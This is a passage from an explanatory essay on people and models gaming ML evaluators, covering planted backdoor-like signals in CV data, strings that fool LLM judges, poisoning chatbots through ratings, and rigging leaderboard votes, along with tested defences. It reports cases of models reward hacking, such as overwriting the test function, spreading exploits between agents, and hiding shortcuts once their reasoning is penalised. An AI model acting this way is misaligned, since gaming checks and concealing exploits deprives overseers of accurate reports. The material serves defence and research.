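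The researchers tested their bound on two common kinds of classifier, trained on synthetic and US census data that two collectives had altered. It held in 118 of 120 cases, but in more than a quarter of the set-ups it did not guarantee any success.

An operator shouldn't rely on rival groups to cancel each other out. Nearly all applicants and test takers want the same label, a high score, so competing coaches are more likely to have no effect on each other or to help each other. Conflict is more likely where groups want opposite outcomes, as when fans promote an artist whom other people are trying to demote.

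### Leverage or manipulation?

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They have in mind gig workers whose work depends on a platform's models but who can't influence those models individually. Coordinating their data gives these workers some bargaining power. In their study of two collectives, Karan and colleagues object to calling such people "attackers" and the platform's engineers "defenders", because those words imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. They don't claim all collective action is beneficial, and they accept that some people could misuse their findings.

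For the platform, a planted signal is technically similar to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when the trigger is present. A client looking for a database administrator may find someone who only added a symbol, and a qualified freelancer who had never heard of the plan loses the job.

Some coordinated groups correct an evaluator, while others game it. Hardt and colleagues describe groups that teach a model to ignore a feature, such as video creators who don't want length to affect their ranking. If length has nothing to do with quality, those creators are correcting the evaluator. Workers who teach a model to associate a meaningless symbol with a high score are gaming it by the causal definition, even if they have good reason to resent the platform. An operator can distinguish correction from gaming by checking whether the retrained model agrees better or worse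 with independent evidence of quality. The operator should also give people a way to report unfair features, because a group that can get one removed by asking has less reason to alter its data.

### Deciding what to retrain on

Users can't change an evaluator that is never retrained, but it will go out of date. One defence when retraining is differentially private training, which limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, show in theory and in experiments that this also weakens collectives. However, stronger privacy makes the model less useful, and a larger collective can still succeed. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments by Cinà and colleagues in which stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated models, also made classifiers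 harder to manipulate but slightly less accurate.

The remaining steps are inferences from the bound and the experiments, and operators should treat them as proposals to test.

The most valuable step is probably to train on labels that users can't set, such as blind human marks or later job performance. In the CV experiments, a collective that couldn't control the labels needed between roughly 275 and 1,250 altered CVs, compared with fewer than 125 when it could. The operator should also strip hidden or unusual formatting from the text before human markers see it and before training. This would remove a signal that relies on a rare symbol. A signal made of ordinary words would survive, but it is more common in honest submissions, so the collective would need more members.

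The operator can also limit how much of the training data each group supplies by capping near-identical submissions, or submissions from one school or seller. Random sampling doesn't help, because it leaves the collective's share unchanged. Suppose 500 of 25,000 CVs share a template that contains a phrase found in one in 1,000 ordinary CVs. At 2% of the data, the bound guarantees at least 95% success. If the operator keeps only 25 of the 500, their share falls to about 0.1% and the guarantee nearly disappears. But if no ordinary CV contains the phrase, even 25 copies may be enough for the evaluator to learn it.

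Before retraining, the operator can search the new data for words and phrases that used to be rare, have become more common and nearly always appear with the same label. If a phrase rises from 10 CVs to 150, and 148 of those have the label "web developer", someone who knows the field needs to check what it is. It may be the name of a new programming tool, in which case the model should learn it.

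The operator also needs data that a collective is unlikely to have influenced, such as work submitted in supervised sessions and marked blind by people. It should keep part of this data out of training and use it for testing. An evaluator that has learned to respond to a planted signal can still pass this test, because the signal won't appear in the data.

To find the signal, the operator has to add it to submissions and see whether the model's labels change. Hardt and colleagues measured success this way, adding the symbol to every test CV and counting the predictions that matched the target. An operator can do the same with each suspicious phrase, using trusted submissions that don't deserve the label. Suppose the new model labels 60 of 1,000 such CVs "web developer". Adding an equally rare but unrelated phrase raises the number to 65, while adding the suspicious phrase raises it to 710.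 If the suspicious phrase is meaningless, somebody has probably taught the model to associate it with the label, deliberately or not. The operator should run the old model on the same CVs to check that the effect is new. This test can miss signals that the search for suspicious phrases didn't find, including combinations of ordinary words.

If the test finds a signal, the operator can delete the phrase from the training data and keep the rest of each submission, as long as the submission's label is reliable. The operator can then retrain the model, repeat the test, and use the new model on a random tenth of submissions while the old model scores the rest. To find out whether the new model is more accurate, the operator can compare each model's scores with blind human marks for a sample of the submissions it scored. If people know which model will score them, the operator can also see how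 each model changes what they submit.

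## Protecting reward models from users who adapt

Chatbot developers also retrain their models on user data, including ratings of the chatbot's answers. A developer can use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Mistakes in the reward model therefore affect what the other model learns to write.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a model that gives each answer a score, r. The usual method, which Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also assume, is the Bradley–Terry model:

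P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If the two answers have the same score, the model predicts that half of people will prefer A. It predicts 73% if A leads by 1 point and 95% if A leads by 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

Next, a language model writes several answers to each of many questions. The reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace the reward model with a language-model judge, which compares each answer with a reference answer and replies yes, for a reward of 1, or no, for a reward of 0. Other methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate scorer.

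This gives people two ways to game the system. Those whose work is scored by a reward model or judge can look for text that it overrates, and those whose ratings go into the training data can change what the model rewards by rating dishonestly.

### Judges that accept empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in judges when a training run failed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases that announce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The table shows how often judges marked these responses correct on a question set covering many subjects, one of the five used.

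| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Specialised judge, before repair | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Specialised judge, after repair | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM judges, cites error rates "as high as 80-90%" for models including GPT-4o and Claude 4. The table shows how much that summary leaves out, although GPT-4o did worse on some other questions. All of these models are now old.

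To repair the specialised judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled the results as wrong and added them to the judge's original 160,000 training examples. The benefit is clearer on a harder set of reasoning questions, where the unrepaired judge accepted some empty responses about 11% of the time. A repaired judge of the same size accepted them at most 3% of the time, and a larger repaired judge about 5%. The smaller repaired judge still agreed closely with human markers on ordinary answers.

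In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) then tested the repaired judge on empty responses it hadn't seen. They searched through text that language models are likely to write and collected short strings that made a judge output "yes". They counted a question as a failure if any of the strings fooled the judge on it. In 22 of 24 tests on six general-purpose judges, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. They fooled the repaired judge on 2% to 10%, depending on the set of questions. Zhao and colleagues' original ten responses almost never fooled the repaired judge in the same tests.

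Those figures are for answers that contain only the string, which a human reader would notice at once. Someone trying to game a judge would more likely add something to a real but wrong answer. When Li and colleagues did this, one specialised judge, Omni-Judge, accepted 58.1% of the wrong answers and a small Llama model accepted 27.5%. The other general-purpose judges tested this way accepted at most 23%, and the repaired judge accepted none.

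Li and colleagues also tried to repair Omni-Judge by training it on strings they had found on other models. Before the repair, strings held out of training fooled it 30.4% of the time. The rate was 32.3% after training on an ordinary sample of strings, but 10.0% after training on a balanced mix of nine types. It was 12.3% on 3,954 new strings from a second search. As with the medical exam grader, the repair works better when the training examples cover many kinds of exploit.

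These judges had a reference answer to compare with, while a model that marks essays or CVs usually doesn't. One of Li and colleagues' tests is closer to that situation. A reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5 gave 4 or more to 37.7% of answers that should have scored poorly, and to 80.9% when the researchers used their strings. The test covered only 100 cases and one reward model.

### A population and a model searching for exploits

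The failed training run shows that a model can find an exploit without anyone telling it to look for one. It searches somewhat like a group of applicants does, but in very different circumstances.

| | People who share advice | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | One per submission, plus any practice on public models | Often thousands in a single training step |
| Feedback | A mark or a decision, sometimes weeks later | A score for every answer, straight away |
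| Sharing | Tips and templates, which change as people pass them on | One set of weights, so a rewarded answer affects all later ones |
| Cost of a failed trial | A fee, a lost job or a penalty | A little computing time |
| Outside information | Help pages, leaks and coaches | Earlier training and whatever the task gives it access to |

If each training step scores 16 answers to each of 64 questions, the model receives 102,400 scores in 100 steps. A coach with 1,000 clients who each take a test twice a year would need about 51 years to collect as many.

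Models differ in how readily they learn to exploit a reward. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for solving programming problems but left it able to overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed, and then did it 79% of the time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many training set-ups in which models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for some. Li and colleagues' results fall in between. Their model settled on answers that wrongly passed in 5 of 10 training runs on one set of maths problems and 3 of 10 on another.

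One likely reason for the difference is that training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. If a model writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, it will do so about ten times in 102,400 trials, and each reward will make the exploit more likely. If it writes the exploit once in ten million answers, it has only a 1% chance of doing so at all in that many trials. A person who reads about the exploit online can use it on the first try.

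AI agents in teams can also pick up exploits from each other, which is closer to coaching. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Agents cheated far more often if they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted than if they worked alone. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but many agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that small open models could pass an exploit on to stronger commercial ones. On hard tasks, the exploit could spread more strongly after the first agent had left, because the shared code had accumulated more persuasive justifications for it. People may also copy a trick more readily after seeing it succeed, but neither study tested people.

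### Penalising what a model admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes say openly in it that they are taking a shortcut, meaning an exploit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

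These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all answers. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to their number. It would then have gone from 11 silent and 89 open shortcuts to 46 silent and 80 open. A developer who counted only the open ones would see a drop of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

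The result resembles the falling hit rates of Pearson's template detector, since in both cases a penalty made the visible sign rarer without stopping the behaviour. Pearson's test takers switched templates on purpose, but a model can hide a shortcut without planning to, because training makes whatever is penalised less frequent, including the words that describe the shortcut. People can also respond to a penalty by giving up the exploit and doing honest work.

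Applicants don't normally hand in their reasoning either. The nearest equivalent is a question on the application form about whether they used AI. If an employer marks down everyone who says yes, fewer applicants will probably say yes, whether or not fewer use AI. Google's run doesn't show how large this effect would be in people, but it is a reason for employers not to penalise disclosures they rely on to find out who used AI.

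### Planting claims through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that users may be able to teach a chatbot false claims by rating its answers, even though they can't write its training examples. In the experiments, a simulated user writes prompts that lead the model to give a normal answer about half the time and a false one the other half, then gives a thumbs-up only to the false answers. When the developer trains on these ratings, the model learns to prefer the false claim, even in response to ordinary questions.

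The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted to train it to treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the user had written the prompts. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

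The planted claim had much less effect when the researchers asked what the animal was. With a few thousand ratings, the model went back to its original answer. Even in a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them planted, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. With the original 2,000 ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks.

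The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. In another experiment, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. This fits the theory that a tiny group can plant a signal in a classifier if hardly any other data contain that signal. So a provider can't rely on having many honest users. Ten accounts could supply 100 ratings with ten each, and none would look unusually active.

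Hillel and colleagues tested only two 7-billion-parameter models, and commercial providers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't examine. The training methods also used the ratings directly, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a separate reward model. The effect was far weaker with a second common training method, although the researchers call it comparable to their main result. With that method, the model chose the false claim only 11% of the time on multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers.

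### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, so its scores work like a reward model's, except that each score applies to a whole model instead of a single answer. A high rank is good publicity, which gives companies and their supporters a reason to cheat.

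People who want to manipulate a leaderboard that hides model names while they vote must first work out which models they are voting on. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier could usually recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on past votes, moving a model from second place to first took 696 false votes, and moving another from fifth to first took 3,127. Because the attacker voted only when the chosen model came up, this required 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second. The leaderboard's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

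Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can use nearly every vote to raise a model's ranking, including votes between two other models. In a simplified example, three models meet equally often and are ranked by their average win rate. A wins 50% of its contests with B and 70% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 50% against A and 80% against C, for an average of 65%, so B ranks first. If false votes reduce B's win rate against C to 65%, its average falls to 57.5% and A moves into first place, even though none of the false votes involved A.

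In Min and colleagues' idealised simulation, adding 20,000 false votes to about 1.7 million real ones raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting only when that model appeared raised it by about four places. On a smaller leaderboard of 25 anonymous models, the gains were about three to five places.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added up to 10,000 false votes to a set of about 100,000 and moved some models up by as many as 20 places. Fewer than 2,000 were enough to gain two or three places. They also tried two methods that need no false votes. In the first, a user asks questions only in a language that the favoured model handles well, then votes honestly. In the second, someone who can submit models adds copies of one that usually loses to the favourite but beats its rivals. Combining all the methods raised a model by up to 45 places. A leaderboard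 with millions of votes would take more effort to move.

A developer who trains a reward model on public votes inherits these problems. The votes may reflect what voters wanted to promote, and the choice of questions can distort the data even if every vote is honest.

### Making honest ratings the best strategy

An operator can also combine ratings so that people gain little by rating dishonestly. Suppose five people rate an answer from 1 to 10, and their honest ratings are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6.

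| What the raters do | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| One switches from 6 to 10 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Both switch from 6 to 10 | 4, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Three (5, 6 and 6) switch to 10 | 4, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 7.8 | 10 |

With five raters, the median (the middle rating) protects against one or two who exaggerate. If three coordinate, they control the median completely, and the mean does better. Replacing the mean with the median is therefore not enough for an operator that expects organised groups.

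A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they think. The median has this property when each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating. A rater who thinks the answer deserves 5 can raise the median to 6 by reporting 10, but that moves it away from the result she wants. If a seller is paying her for the highest possible result, she gains by misreporting, and the median is no longer strategyproof.

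Real reward models have to learn about many features at once, which gives raters more ways to exaggerate. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a system chooses between two answers. If we call the features accuracy and clarity, answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for clarity. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about clarity. If both are honest, A is worth a total of 1 to them and B is worth 0.75, so the system chooses A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike clarity as much as she likes accuracy. This cancels out the other rater's preference, so the system chooses B, which she prefers.

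Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse one published method in which, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But they also prove that a strategyproof method, which fully protects against this, can't guarantee k raters more than 1/k of the total benefit that the best choice would give them.

The proof treats choosing a model as an election in which the raters are the voters. A classic voting theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater is bad when everyone else disagrees with them, and a fixed pair of options is bad when nobody likes either. These are worst cases, and even following one rater can work well when raters mostly agree.

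Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it. The result also approaches the best possible one with enough raters and enough comparisons from each.

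The method needs raters' preferences to be weighted sums of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature independently. Neither condition obviously holds for language models. For example, an answer often can't become more detailed without becoming longer. The guarantee covers one rater who lies while the others' reports stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a coach who tells a hundred people how to rate.

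### Defences that researchers have tested

Repairing a judge can prevent exploits in training as well as in tests. Li and colleagues repaired a Qwen judge, and none of the 20 training runs with the repaired version ended in answers that wrongly passed, compared with 8 of 20 before the repair. But exploits persisted when they trained a larger model or used a different judge.

Filtering suspicious strings helped some judges much more than others. Removing strings that contained special symbols or words resembling a verdict reduced Omni-Judge's error rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The Qwen judge's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. An operator has to test a filter on its own judge before relying on it.

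Zhao and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several judgements, didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Larger judges were often easier to fool. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot, but this works only if the judge has a reference answer. Without one, a judge grading an essay has to see the question to tell whether the essay answers it.

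For leaderboards, Min and colleagues tested three defences on past votes:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- Flagging users whose votes differ from the usual pattern worked until the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
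- Discarding votes that contradict a model's past record still left the best attacks with a gain of six or seven places. This filter also removes honest votes for a model that is better than its record suggests.

Vote limits, login requirements and bot tests make all of these attacks harder to carry out. They work best against one person with many accounts. A company whose thousand real employees each vote a few times would be much more difficult to stop.

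### Defences that rest on analogy

An operator could use a language model to look for weaknesses in a scorer of people's writing, since a model can test far more submissions than people can. The operator would train the model against a private copy of the scorer, then have people mark the highest-scoring texts without seeing the scores. A high score with a low human mark points to a possible exploit. This method should find exploits that consist of wording, but it would miss those that depend on outside information, such as a leaked question. The model may also drift towards strange text that no applicant would submit.

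The results of *LLM Hypnosis* suggest that users who rate answers should not also choose the prompts, because the planted claims spread through prompts that the same users had written. If the provider trained only on ratings of answers to its own prompts, sent to randomly chosen users, a group could no longer decide what its members rate. The group could still favour a style or opinion wherever it came up. The provider would also learn less about what people really ask, which is the main reason to collect ratings from users.

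It could also limit how much influence each account and each group of similar accounts has on training, as an operator can with near-identical CVs. The false financial news took only 100 ratings, so the limit would have to apply to each claim or topic, not just to the total. Sudden agreement about an obscure subject is worth checking, although many people may have read the same news.

After each retraining, the provider should check unusual claims in the ratings by asking the new model about them in both multiple-choice and open questions. Hillel and colleagues' invented animal showed up clearly in multiple-choice questions but hardly at all in open ones. For a reward model, the equivalent test is to score pairs of answers that differ only in the suspicious claim and compare the results with the choices of paid raters who haven't seen the users' ratings.
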